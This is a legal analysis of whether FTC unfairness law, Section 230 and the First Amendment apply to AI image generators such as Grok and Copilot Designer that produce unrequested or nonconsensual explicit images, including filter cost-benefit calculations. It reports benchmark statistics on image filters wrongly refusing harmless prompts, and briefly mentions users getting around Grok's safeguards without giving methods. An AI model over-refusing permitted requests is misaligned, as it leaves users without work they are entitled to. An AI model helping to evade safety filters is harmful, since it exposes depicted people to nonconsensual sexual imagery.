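A company would reply that Section 5(n) protects "consumers", a word the FTC Act does not define. In ordinary speech, a consumer is someone who buys or uses a product. The avoidability requirement arguably relies on the same meaning, because it depends on whether people could have chosen better, and the 1980 statement explains it in terms of buyers' purchasing decisions. On this reading, a woman whose photograph a stranger altered might have a claim under privacy law, but she would not be a consumer under Section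 5.

The history of the Act favors a broader reading. A 1937 House report on the proposed ban on unfair practices, quoted by Wald, described the ban as a way to prevent practices that "injuriously affect the general public". The report also said that the amendment would protect "the consumer" as fully as it protected honest merchants, so it seems to use "the consumer" and "the general public" interchangeably. The free razor blades in the 1980 statement likewise endangered small children who were not the company's customers. Section 5(n) refers to "consumers" without limiting the word to the business's own customers.

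The FTC has followed the broader reading for years, including in its complaints against Brian Westby, Craig Brittain and EMP Media. Courts have accepted similar claims in contested cases, first in *Accusearch* and later in *Neovi*, where fraudsters drew checks on other people's bank accounts. Herrine notes that regulators have more recently used unfairness law to protect gig workers and small businesses. However, he describes these workers and businesses as purchasers, and many depicted persons are not purchasers.

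Given these precedents, a court would probably treat depicted persons as consumers. The narrower reading still has some support in the text, and a judge who owes the FTC no deference could adopt it. The agency could reduce that risk by starting with victims who had X accounts, since they used a service of the same corporate group. According to Popular AI, Virginia and Oregon argue in their suits that the companies' safety promises shaped what people could expect when they posted photographs on X.

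If a case relied on harm to X users, the company could argue that they could have avoided it by keeping their photographs private. But many of them posted pictures before Grok could edit them, when they had as little reason to expect the harm as Orkin's customers had to expect higher fees. Users today might well know the risk, but hiding every photograph from the public would be a heavy burden, and someone could still use a copy or a picture posted by a friend. The performer who tried blocking Grok said that it did not help either.

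Removal is also a limited remedy. The Washington State Attorney General notes that, starting in May 2026, the Take It Down Act requires platforms to honor removal requests. This gives victims a more dependable option than Orkin's unannounced refunds, but they first have to discover the image, and by then strangers may have seen or copied it.

### Verdicts for the four situations

An adult who receives an explicit image from a harmless prompt could not reasonably have avoided it the first time, unless the company had given a clear and specific warning. The claim that the user could not reasonably have avoided the harm weakens with each further incident, and it largely fails if the user had chosen an adult mode whose label covered that kind of content.

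Harm to a child is usually unavoidable, because the child can't be expected to foresee it and the parent often has no reason to expect it. The company's best defense would be a prominent, working parental control that the parent chose not to use.

When a model generates a nude image of a real person without being asked for one, the person depicted has no chance to prevent it. Choosing a setting such as "spicy" may defeat the user's own complaint, but the test under Section 5(n) is whether injured consumers could reasonably have avoided the harm "themselves", so the user's choice shouldn't count against the person depicted. The main uncertainty is whether the court accepts that depicted people are consumers.

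The same reasoning applies when a user asks a model to undress someone. The user could easily have avoided making the image, but the injured person is the one depicted. Popular AI reports that X's safety team said people deliberately got around Grok's safeguards. That is relevant to whether the company is responsible for its users' actions, but it doesn't make the harm any easier for the depicted person to avoid.

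## Weighing the harm against the cost of safeguards

A practice isn't unfair if its benefits to consumers or to competition outweigh the injury it causes, even if consumers couldn't avoid that injury. An image generator gives millions of people pictures they want, but some of them also get unwanted explicit pictures. If a court weighed that harm against the benefits of the whole product, it would nearly always rule for the company. But it might well rule for the FTC if it weighed the harm only against what the public gains from the company leaving out a filter.

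Section 5(n) weighs the injury from an "act or practice" against the benefits of that practice, but it doesn't define how broad a practice is. The benefits are enormous if the practice is offering an image generator. But if it is offering one without checking the finished pictures, the only benefit is a slightly cheaper and faster service that blocks fewer harmless images by mistake.

The 1980 policy statement supports the narrower comparison. The FTC wrote that to be unfair, a practice must be "injurious in its net effects" and that the agency would consider the costs of a remedy, including burdens on the flow of information and weaker incentives to innovate. Those costs matter only if one compares the practice with whatever would replace it.

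### The tractor case

The FTC made this kind of comparison in *In the Matter of International Harvester Company* (1984). Harvester's gasoline tractors had a fuel tank just above and behind the engine. On a hot day the fuel could pass its boiling point while the closed cap held the pressure in. If the driver then opened the cap, gasoline could shoot as high as twenty feet, fall back on the driver and catch fire. The pressure could also make the engine sputter as if it were running out of fuel, which gave drivers a reason to open the cap and check.

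Such accidents were rare. Harvester had built about 1.3 million of these tractors since 1939 by the commissioners' count, or 1.6 million according to the original complaint. The record contained more than 90 incidents. Twelve caused significant burns, and one of those was fatal. Harvester calculated one incident for every 500 million hours of operation.

The company knew about the danger for seventeen years before it told its customers directly. It had warned its dealers in 1958, but they generally didn't pass such bulletins on. In 1963 it added a warning to the manuals for new tractors, without mentioning that fuel might erupt. In August 1980 it wrote to about 630,000 customers, explained the hazard and offered them a free replacement cap. The campaign cost about $2.8 million, or less than five dollars per customer.

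The commissioners weighed that expense against the burns and the death, and had "no doubt" that the comparison favored disclosure. They added that a clearly worded warning in the manual might have been enough, at a lower cost. They did not consider how much 1.3 million tractors were worth to American farmers. If they had, Harvester would have won easily, as would the maker of almost any useful product whose danger could be fixed cheaply.

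They also declined to put an exact price on an injury or a life. In close cases they would give consumers the benefit of the doubt, which they attributed to the agency's special concern for physical safety. But they would not impose millions of dollars in costs to prevent "a bruised elbow". An AI company would say that an adult's glimpse of a woman in lingerie is a similarly minor harm.

The agency used the same method in its case against LabMD, the laboratory that exposed patient records. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the commissioners relied largely on evidence of low-cost fixes the laboratory could have adopted.

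*International Harvester* is a limited precedent because it concerned a warning, not the tractor's design. The FTC never alleged that the fuel tank was in the wrong place, and the commissioners assumed that other positions had their own drawbacks, such as greater vulnerability in a collision. Unlike a warning, a filter takes pictures away from people who did nothing wrong. The case is therefore good support for requiring a company to disclose the problem, but requiring a filter needs further evidence about what it would block.

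A company could also object that, in hindsight, nearly every accident looks preventable by one cheap measure. If the FTC could name one missing safeguard at a time, each might pass the cost-benefit test even though fifty together would ruin the product. The fair comparison is probably between the product as sold and the product with every safeguard the FTC says it should have had. If no safeguard would work and the only remedy is to withdraw the generator, the comparison should include the value of the whole generator.

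### What safeguards take away

An explicit picture has almost no value to someone who asked for a picture of a car accident. The benefits a court would have to weigh are mostly useful outputs that safeguards block by mistake.

Lawful adult content is the most obvious benefit that safeguards could reduce. A ban on all nudity would deprive adults who want it, but a company could instead block nudity only when the user hasn't asked for it or has left adult mode off. The loss of this benefit is therefore a strong argument against a general ban but only a weak one against a filter for unrequested output.

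Artistic and medical uses are harder to protect because they may require nudity that isn't sexual. A filter that reacts to bare skin can block a teacher's request for a life-drawing figure or a clinic's request for an illustration of a breast examination. Such requests are probably a small share of the total, but a refusal may harm these users more than it harms someone making a birthday card.

Safeguards can also raise prices and slow the service down. The commissioners in *International Harvester* reasoned that customers pay a seller's compliance costs through higher prices. An image filter is likely to add only a modest cost, since running a classifier usually takes far less computing than generating the image it checks, but testing and human review are more expensive.

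Those fixed costs hurt competition because a small developer must spread them over fewer users. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can supply a filter, but users can usually switch it off. A strict duty might therefore force these developers to retrain the model or stop publishing it. If only the largest companies could meet the FTC's standard, consumers would have fewer generators to choose from. This is a good argument against a rule for the whole industry, but it is much weaker as a defense for Microsoft or xAI, which run their products on servers they control and can filter every image before the user sees it.

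When a model undresses someone at a user's request, the company might call that a benefit to a consumer because the user got what he wanted. A court needn't give that benefit much weight. In a footnote to the 1980 statement, the FTC wrote that public policies can help it decide how much various costs and benefits should count, and the laws against nonconsensual intimate images would support discounting this benefit.

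### How accurate the filters are

How much a safeguard takes away depends on its error rate. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, measured both kinds of error in five image-generation services. They wrote harmless prompts that looked harmful, along with harmful versions of the same prompts, and counted how often each service refused. These are the results for the category of sexual content:

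| Service | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 68% | 100% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro (Black Forest Labs) | 62% | 99.5% |
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 36.5% | 100% |
| DALL-E 3 through OpenAI's developer interface | 34% | 98.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with an add-on image checker | 7.5% | 16.5% |

Ordinary requests, such as one for a picture of a lighthouse, would be refused far less often than the prompts in this test, because the researchers wanted borderline prompts and kept the ones that another model, Chameleon, tended to refuse. Most of the services also combine a prompt filter with an image filter, and a prompt filter does little to prevent output the user didn't request.

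Imagen 3 refused about three more harmful prompts out of 200 than DALL-E 3 through the developer interface, and it refused twice as many harmless ones. A company in Google's position would struggle to argue that safety required all of that over-blocking. Across all nine categories in the study, though, Cheng and colleagues found that safer responses to harmful prompts went with more refusals of harmless ones. The rank correlation was about 0.90, where 1 would mean that the two always rose together.

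Stable Diffusion's checker is a weak filter that blocked few harmless prompts but let most of the harmful ones through. On the harmless prompts in the sexual category, 6% of its responses contained images that at least two of three AI judges rated harmful, compared with none for Imagen 3 or for DALL-E 3 through the developer interface. This is close to a measure of unrequested explicit output, but the prompts were chosen to be risky, and the systems differ in their underlying models as well as their filters.

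A user who gets a wrongful refusal can reword the prompt. When the researchers had a language model rewrite the harmless prompts, the refusal rate in the sexual category fell from 36.5% to 7% for ChatGPT, but only from 68% to 50.5% for Imagen 3. Only about two-thirds of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning, so the rewording would often have produced a different picture from the one the user wanted.

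In the experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, the classifier flagged roughly 1% of images, perhaps mostly by mistake, which is a rough guide for ordinary prompts. Classifiers differ so much in strictness that a company has considerable choice over where to set the balance. The five services in *OVERT* date from 2023 and 2024, so current filters may do better. The companies' own logs would be the best evidence, and the FTC can demand them.

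### A hypothetical filter

Suppose a generator makes 10 million images a day, and 1 in 20,000 is explicit although the user didn't ask for it. The company could add a filter that stops 90% of those images but wrongly blocks 0.5% of all images. These figures are invented.

Without the filter, users receive 500 unrequested explicit images a day. The filter prevents 450 of those exposures but also blocks about 50,000 harmless images, or about 111 for each exposure prevented. Fewer than 1% of the blocked images are explicit, even though the filter classifies more than 99% of all images correctly. Explicit images are so rare in this example that even a small error rate on harmless images causes the filter to block far more harmless images than explicit ones.

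The general formula is:

harmless images blocked per exposure prevented = wrongful blocking rate ÷ (rate of explicit output × share caught)

In this example, the filter makes 0.005 ÷ (0.00005 × 0.9), or about 111, wrongful refusals for each exposure it prevents. It is worth having if one exposure does more harm than 111 wrongful refusals. If each refusal takes ten seconds of the user's time, 111 of them take about eighteen minutes. Many adults would rather see an unwanted picture of someone in underwear than lose eighteen minutes, but few parents would let a young child see a graphic image to save that much time.

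The refusals may burden users even less than this. Because each image is partly random, the service can discard a blocked image and generate another without telling the user. If the second attempt usually passes, the filter adds only about half a percent more computing and a short delay. But some subjects will trigger the filter every time. A disproportionate share of the 50,000 blocked images would then be ones requested by people such as swimwear sellers and art teachers, who might find the product nearly useless.

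The next table changes the assumptions. All of its figures are hypothetical too.

| Where the filter runs | Images a day | Explicit and unrequested | Share caught | Harmless images blocked | Exposures prevented a day | Blocked per exposure prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All images | 10 million | 1 in 20,000 | 90% | 0.5% | 450 | 111 |
| All images, better filter | 10 million | 1 in 20,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 475 | 21 |
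| Child accounts, strict filter | 500,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 99% | 2% | 25 | 404 |
| Images of real people | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.5% | 90 | 6 |

A better filter changes the result most by wrongly blocking fewer harmless images. Cutting that error rate from 0.5% to 0.1% matters much more than raising the share of harmful images caught from 90% to 95%. So if a competitor already uses a more accurate filter that the company could license or copy, the company's case for doing without one is much weaker.

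On child accounts, the strict filter blocks 404 harmless images for each exposure it prevents. That could still be justified, because the injury is more serious and the company can't count lawful adult content as a benefit to children. But 404 is an average, and preventing the last few exposures means blocking far more harmless images for each one. On the same accounts, the ordinary filter would prevent 22 or 23 exposures a day and block 2,500 harmless images. The strict filter prevents about two more and blocks another 7,500, which is over 3,300 for each additional exposure prevented. The FTC could defend demanding the ordinary filter far more easily than demanding the strict one.

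For images of real people, the table is based on the assumptions that the company can tell when a prompt names someone or includes a photograph, and that explicit output is more common for such prompts. Under those assumptions, the filter blocks about six harmless images for each explicit one. A fake nude can damage someone's career, so this is an easy case for the FTC.

A filter is even easier to justify when users often request the images it is meant to block. In AI Forensics' sample of Grok's output, 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire. If a filter caught 90% of those and wrongly blocked 0.5% of the rest, it would make about one mistake for every 200 images it stopped. This calculation overstates the filter's accuracy because not every image of a person in minimal attire injures someone, but over-blocking would still be a weak reason for having no filter.

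These results all depend on the rate at which a generator produces explicit images without a request, and outsiders don't know that rate. If it were 1 in 200,000 instead of 1 in 20,000, the first filter would block about 1,100 harmless images for each exposure it prevented, and a court could reasonably conclude that a general filter wasn't worth it for adults.

### Rytr and tools with lawful uses

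The FTC addressed the benefits of generative AI most directly in its case against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant. For $29 a month, a subscriber could generate unlimited text in 43 categories, including emails, blog posts and, from April 2021, "Testimonial & Review".

In its 2024 complaint *In the Matter of Rytr LLC*, the FTC alleged that Rytr's review feature invented details its users never supplied. One user typed only "this product" and "dog shampoo", and Rytr returned a review in which a delighted dog owner described a pet that was shedding less and had a shinier coat. Twenty-four subscribers each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One generated over 83,000 for moving and packing services, and another generated more than 39,200 in a single month for replica designer handbags and watches.

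In the first of two counts, the FTC charged Rytr with giving others the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive, a theory that makes a supplier liable for equipping someone else to deceive. In the second, it charged Rytr with unfairness, alleging that fake reviews would mislead shoppers and take sales from honest businesses. On the third limb of the unfairness test, it asserted that the feature had "no or de minimis" legitimate use, which would leave practically nothing to weigh against the injury.

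Consumer groups supported the case. Truth in Advertising (2024) stressed that users could get a review of a product without entering any actual experience with it, and Consumer Reports (2024) called the resulting injury substantial and foreseeable. Rytr withdrew the feature and settled. The final order, dated December 16, 2024, barred the company from offering any service dedicated to or marketed for generating reviews.

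The commissioners had split 3–2 along party lines. McDowell and Gorecki (2024) called the unfairness count novel in *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* and pointed out that the complaint didn't identify any Rytr review used to mislead a consumer. Both dissents appear in the FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024).

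Commissioner Melissa Holyoak wrote the dissent on unfairness. She doubted that the FTC had shown a likely injury, but her main complaint was that it had ignored the benefits of the review-writing feature. She argued that the feature saved people time and might have led some of them to write honest reviews they would otherwise have skipped. Even an inaccurate draft could help. For example, a dog owner who read in a draft that a shampoo reduced shedding might remember that her own dog was shedding more, and write that instead. Holyoak also thought the majority should have weighed the benefits of the whole subscription, which gave unlimited access to more than forty kinds of text, instead of looking at only one feature.

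Andrew Ferguson joined that dissent and wrote his own about the other count. He objected that people can also use pencils, word processors and billboards to deceive. He compared Rytr's tool to the Betamax video recorder, which the Supreme Court found did not violate copyright law because it had substantial lawful uses. In his view, the supplier of such a tool is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a particular customer will use the tool to break the law. He conceded that he might have supported the complaint if the feature truly had no lawful use.

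Paul Lekas, writing for the software industry association SIIA, made the same point by asking ChatGPT for five fictional customer reviews of blue jeans. He got them almost at once, with details about fit and shipping that he hadn't requested. He argued that if Rytr's feature was unlawful, it was hard to see why a general chatbot wasn't.

The FTC adopted the dissenters' view a year later. It set the order aside on December 22, 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). In his AI Action Plan, President Trump had instructed the agency to review its past orders and undo any that unduly burdened AI innovation. Inside Privacy described this as the first FTC action to carry out that instruction.

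In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, Ferguson, by then the chairman, and Mark Meador concluded that the complaint had failed to plead a violation because it hadn't shown a likely injury and had dismissed the tool's benefits without "empirical or even qualitative evidence". They added that people generally benefit from new tools, although almost every tool has both legal and illegal uses.

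That last step is the broad comparison, which weighs the harm against the value of the whole tool. It is hard to reconcile with *International Harvester*, where the Commission never discussed the value of tractors in general. The commissioners in Rytr also didn't explain what honest purpose 83,000 reviews of moving services might have served. They heard no opposing argument because Rytr had agreed to the reversal, and their decision doesn't bind courts or state attorneys general.

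The original case was still weak on this part of the test, partly because the FTC banned the entire feature, so all the feature's benefits counted against the ban. The FTC could instead have demanded a limit on the number of reviews per user, or required that the software stop inventing experiences. Either measure would have kept most of the benefits that Holyoak described, and the FTC could have defended its cost much as it defended the cost of Harvester's letters.

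An image generator has lawful uses, so under the reasoning of the *Rytr* reversal, the FTC couldn't condemn one merely because users might make fake nude pictures of people with it. Alston & Bird quotes Christopher Mufarrige, director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, making the same point. An app built only to make nude pictures of real people without their consent would be different, because Ferguson himself says the law can apply to a product whose only reasonable use is to help someone break the law.

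Grok falls between these two. It has many lawful uses, but the injury is much better documented than in *Rytr*, where nobody could identify a single published review. Requiring xAI to block sexualized edits of real people's photographs would preserve nearly all of those uses.

Unrequested explicit output is the least like *Rytr*, because Holyoak's objection about misuse of a neutral service doesn't apply when the user hasn't asked for anything improper.

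## Responsibility, platform immunity and free speech

A company could lose on all three parts of the unfairness test and still have defenses. It could blame the user or another company for the harm. It could claim immunity under Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. Or it could argue that the First Amendment protects the images its model generates.

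### When someone else helped to cause the harm

To be unfair under Section 5(n), a practice must cause injury or be likely to, but it need not be the only cause. In the leading case, *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the Ninth Circuit ruled against a company that made checks for strangers.

Neovi ran a website called Qchex. A customer typed in a name and a bank account number, and Qchex produced a check on that account and delivered it. Neovi did little to confirm that the customer had any right to use the account, and con artists entered other people's details. Over about six years, Qchex produced more than 150,000 checks, worth over $400 million, for customers whose accounts it later froze for fraud.

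Neovi argued that the con artists had caused the losses. The court answered that a company can cause an injury by contributing to someone else's scheme, if the injury predictably results from what the company does. Neovi had built and controlled the system, and it knew about the fraud. The court held Neovi liable for its own unfair practice of creating and delivering unverified checks, not for helping wrongdoers.

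*Neovi* differs from the "means and instrumentalities" theory the FTC used against Rytr, which requires that someone eventually be deceived. That theory goes back to *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), a Supreme Court case about a manufacturer that labeled partly cotton underwear as wool. Shopkeepers knew what the labels meant but their customers didn't, and the Court reasoned that someone who gives another the means of fraud is a wrongdoer too. A fake nude can injure the person it depicts without deceiving anyone, so *Neovi* is the better precedent for images.

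A request to undress someone with Grok works much like a Qchex order. The user supplies something that belongs to another person, here a photograph, and the company's system turns it into something harmful without checking for permission. xAI can't easily verify that the person in a photograph consented, but it can refuse to sexualize photographs of real people.

The comparison is weaker for a generator that few people abuse. Fraud was a large part of Qchex's business, whereas one abusive request in a million may be hard to call a predictable consequence of offering the product. A company also has a much better defense if the user needed ingenuity to produce an abusive image than if a one-line request was enough. According to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), xAI has begun suing users it accuses of evading Grok's blocks to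 make sexual images of people without their consent. Holding those users liable need not relieve xAI of responsibility.

Marketing can weaken that defense. In the Rytr case, Andrew Ferguson relied on the Supreme Court's Betamax ruling, which protected a device with substantial lawful uses. The Court qualified that ruling in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), which held that a company that distributes a product to promote copyright infringement is liable for the resulting infringement. Both are copyright cases, so neither controls Section 5. By analogy, though, a company that advertised that its generator would digitally undress people could not rely on the generator's lawful uses as a defense.

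### Dividing responsibility between developer and deployer

When a model produces explicit output that no one requested, the injury occurs without an intervening wrongdoer, but two companies may be involved, as with Copilot Designer.

Microsoft's position is simpler because it delivered the images to its own users, chose the app's age rating and could have filtered the finished images itself. The Rite Aid case suggests that Section 5(n) has no exception for a company whose supplier built the faulty part.

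OpenAI could argue that Microsoft's choices came between its model and the public. Shane Jones's remark that ChatGPT users avoided many of the images gives that argument some support. Under *Neovi*, a court would ask whether such images were a predictable consequence of supplying the model in that condition, and OpenAI's system card suggests they were. OpenAI's best answer would be that it told Microsoft about the flaw and supplied filters that would have caught it. *International Harvester* weakens this answer, because Harvester had warned its dealers about the fuel hazard, and the FTC still held it responsible for the farmers who never got the warning. But Microsoft could do far more than a tractor dealer to fix the product, so a court might let OpenAI rely more on Microsoft.

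Responsibility is probably best divided according to what each party controls. A developer chooses the training data and the safety training, which a deployer usually can't change. The deployer sets age limits, writes the instructions behind presets and may rewrite users' prompts. If a deployer's software added a woman to a user's prompt before the model received it, the deployer would be mostly at fault.

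A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also filter every image and cut off a careless deployer. A developer that publishes open weights loses that power on release, so the FTC would have to base its case on the model's condition at release and on what the developer could foresee. If two companies cause the same injury, the FTC can sue both or only the one better able to prevent it, and it doesn't need to assign percentages of blame.

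### Section 230 and the author of an image

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, a social network generally can't be sued for a user's defamatory post, although a newspaper can be sued for a defamatory letter it prints. The immunity applies when the defendant provides or uses an "interactive computer service", which includes nearly any website, and the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". It covers suits under state law and, courts have generally assumed, civil suits by the FTC.

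The dispute over AI is mostly about the third element. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* explains that a content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Because a person can be responsible "in part", the same item can have several providers, and none of them is immune.

Courts have interpreted "development" through cases about websites that helped their users break the law. In the Ninth Circuit's *Roommates.com* ruling (2008), a housing site required users to disclose characteristics such as their sex through drop-down menus. According to Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, the resulting rule is that a platform loses its immunity if it materially contributes to the unlawful content. The site remained immune for what users wrote in a blank comments box.

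The FTC won the next important case, *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009). Accusearch argued that it was immune because the telephone records it sold came from outside researchers. The Tenth Circuit held that a service is responsible for developing offensive content if it "specifically encourages" what makes the content offensive. Accusearch had taken orders for records it knew to be confidential and paid researchers to get them, so it wasn't immune.

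Judge Timothy Tymkovich agreed with the result for a different reason. He thought the FTC was suing over the company's conduct in obtaining and selling the records, and that Section 230 doesn't protect that conduct, no matter who created the records. That reasoning would help the FTC in a case about releasing a model without safeguards, but the other two judges didn't adopt it.

### Whether generated images are the company's own content

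When a user types "car accident" and gets an image of a woman in her underwear, the harmful part came from the model, and it is hard to identify any other provider of it. Former representative Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, thinks it doesn't cover AI output, as Elizabeth Nolan Brown reports in *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar suggestion at a Supreme Court argument in 2023. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* quotes him as saying that AI-generated poetry and polemics go "beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", but neither his remark nor Cox's binds a court.

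Companies have a better argument when the user asks for the harmful image, because they can say that the tool is neutral and the user is the author. Three lawyers, Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, argue that a generative tool works the same way whether the user's purpose is lawful or not, and that its output depends on what the user enters.

A federal judge in San Francisco, Richard Seeborg, rejected much the same argument in March 2026. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes two lawsuits by people who lost money on Chinese penny stocks promoted in scam advertisements on Facebook. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tool had generated some of the false text and images. Seeborg conceded that the tool would have written nothing without "inspiration from the scammers", but held that the result was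 "still the creation of Meta". In *Suddeth v. Meta*, decided the same day, the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and he found the company immune.

*Bouck* closely fits cases in which a user asks a model to undress someone in a photograph. The user provides the photograph and the instruction, but the model invents the body that injures the person depicted. The "spicy" preset is even less neutral, because it is more like the menus in *Roommates.com* than the blank text box.

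The ruling has limited authority. Seeborg was one trial judge deciding whether the allegations were sufficient for the case to proceed, and in June he dismissed *Bouck* because a federal securities statute barred the plaintiffs' state law claims. Baran and colleagues think he got Section 230 wrong. Still, Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply the immunity to generative AI at this early stage of a case.

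A deployer such as Microsoft could argue that if OpenAI's model created the image, OpenAI was the other content provider and Microsoft merely passed the image on. Accusearch also got its information from outside suppliers, but it lost because it had asked for the very thing that made the records unlawful, whereas Microsoft never asked OpenAI for images of women in lingerie. The FTC would probably reply that Microsoft's own software helped make each image, or follow Tymkovich and say that the case concerned the release of an inadequately tested product. The deployer's argument appears to be untested in court.

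Section 230 would still protect some companies. If a user posts a fake nude on an unrelated website, the website generally isn't liable for that post under consumer protection law. X has a weaker claim to that protection for the pictures that Grok's account posted, because no user wrote those replies.

### The case for protecting outputs as speech

If a company gives up Section 230 immunity by admitting that an image is its own content, it may strengthen its free speech claim. Companies and advocates who make that claim rely mainly on two Supreme Court decisions.

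In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. It held that free speech principles don't change when a new medium appears, and that games are protected even though players shape what happens on the screen. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it reasoned that a social media company engages in protected expression when it decides which posts to display and how to arrange them.

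Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) extended this reasoning to AI in a filing against the FTC's proposed accuracy statement. They argued that developers make expressive choices when they select training data and decide which answers to reward, because no useful model can exist without such judgments. They also argued that users have a constitutional right to receive the output, and that a model's status as a commercial product makes no difference, since books and films are commercial products too. On this view, the FTC can act against a company's billing or marketing claims but not against the content of its model's outputs.

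The argument is very persuasive about political bias, its original subject, and has some force for explicit images as well. Most nudity is protected speech, and an order to block it would restrict pictures based on what they show. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to such content-based rules, which requires the government to prove a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. A few categories fall outside the First Amendment, including obscenity and sexual abuse images of real children, but a picture of an invented adult in her underwear is clearly not in any of them.

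### The replies

Unrequested explicit output has an unusually weak claim to free speech protection because nobody meant to express it. The user asked for something else, and OpenAI treated racy images as a fault in DALL-E 3 and tried to reduce them, so it could hardly present them as its message. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court protected companies' choices. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in a separate opinion in that case, questioned whether a decision left to an AI system still reflects a human being's expressive choice.

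In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the Court also upheld a law that let householders stop mail they considered sexually provocative, reasoning that nobody has a right to press ideas on an unwilling recipient. A filter that blocks nudity only when the user hasn't asked for it works on the same principle, but it will sometimes mistakenly block pictures the user wanted.

A second reply treats a model as a product with a design. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued after the suicide of her teenage son, who had been talking to a chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) recounts that when the boy asked what would happen if he came home right now, the chatbot urged him to do so. Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Orlando refused to dismiss the case. She wasn't prepared to hold,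 at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She let product liability claims proceed if they were about the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not if they were about the ideas it expressed. The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* argues that this distinction between design and words is too convenient, because the injury in *Garcia* came entirely from the chatbot's words. If a plaintiff can turn any complaint about words into a complaint about design, the First Amendment protects very little. The same objection applies to images, because a missing filter causes harm only through the pictures it fails to block.

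The distinction is more meaningful for some safeguards than for others. An age check, a safe default setting or a clear warning can work without anyone examining a particular image. Requiring a warning can still raise a free speech question, and a duty to block nudity always does.

A recent Supreme Court decision would support FTC action to protect children. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court upheld, 6–3, a Texas law requiring age verification on websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. It held that the burden on adults was incidental and applied intermediate scrutiny, which is more lenient than strict scrutiny. *Brown* is a minor obstacle here because the Court in that case distinguished violence from sexual material, which states have long been able to keep from children. But the legal definition of "harmful to minors" is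 demanding, and while graphic pornography meets it, many of Copilot Designer's images probably would not.

### Minnesota's ban on nudification technology

The first major test of these arguments on AI images concerns a Minnesota law written specifically for such images. The governor signed it on May 7, 2026, after legislators voted 197 to 1 in favor, and it took effect on August 1.

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* defines "nudify" as altering or generating an image or video so that it shows an intimate part that an original image of an identifiable person did not show. The result must be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to that person. The law uses the Minnesota criminal code's definition of intimate parts, which includes the inner thigh and the breast.

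Anyone who "owns or controls" a website, app, program or other service must not let users nudify images with it or nudify images for them. Nobody may advertise such a service. Tools that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user to nudify an image, such as conventional photo editors, are exempt.

The state attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person depicted can sue for punitive damages and up to three times their actual damages, including those for mental anguish. The law leaves Section 230 unchanged, so a company that qualified for immunity under Section 230 could still claim it.

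Legislators had heard from three women after a man they trusted nudified photographs of them and dozens of others. One, Megan Hurley, testified that she missed two months of work, used up her savings and went into debt. Her losses are the kind of tangible injury that the FTC emphasized in its 1980 statement.

The law is much stricter than Section 5 because it has no exception for consent and a company can violate it without knowing about the image or intending harm. In other respects it is narrower. It doesn't cover invented people, such as the woman in Jones's car accident picture. It clearly applies when a user asks a model to undress a real person, but less clearly when a model does so unprompted, because the law refers to users who "nudify" an image and to companies that do it "on behalf of a user".

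### xAI's challenge

xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect, and argued that it violated the First Amendment. The company conceded that the state had a legitimate interest in preventing fake nudes of real people without their consent, but said the law went much further. According to Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law*, its examples included shirtless men, people in swimwear and a satirical image of two politicians, J.D. Pritzker and Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers. It also objected to the penalties. TechSpot's *xAI loses legal battle against Minnesota nudification law* relays its calculation that a company whose users made 100,000 such images could owe $50 billion.

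Some of the criticism came from people who were not fond of xAI. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) faulted the legislature for ignoring *State v. Casillas* (2020), in which the Minnesota Supreme Court explained how a law on nonconsensual intimate images could survive strict scrutiny. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota supported an earlier version of the bill but opposed the final one. The US Justice Department also filed in support of xAI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

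The Minnesota Attorney General's Office replied in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the law regulates conduct, because it regulates what a tool can do. It cited *Garcia* and *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), where a federal appeals court in New York upheld limits on software for unlocking DVDs because the limits targeted the code's function. It pointed out that xAI could switch off the image-editing feature selectively. It also argued that the realism requirement excludes satire, and that a consenting adult who wants a nude photograph can take one.

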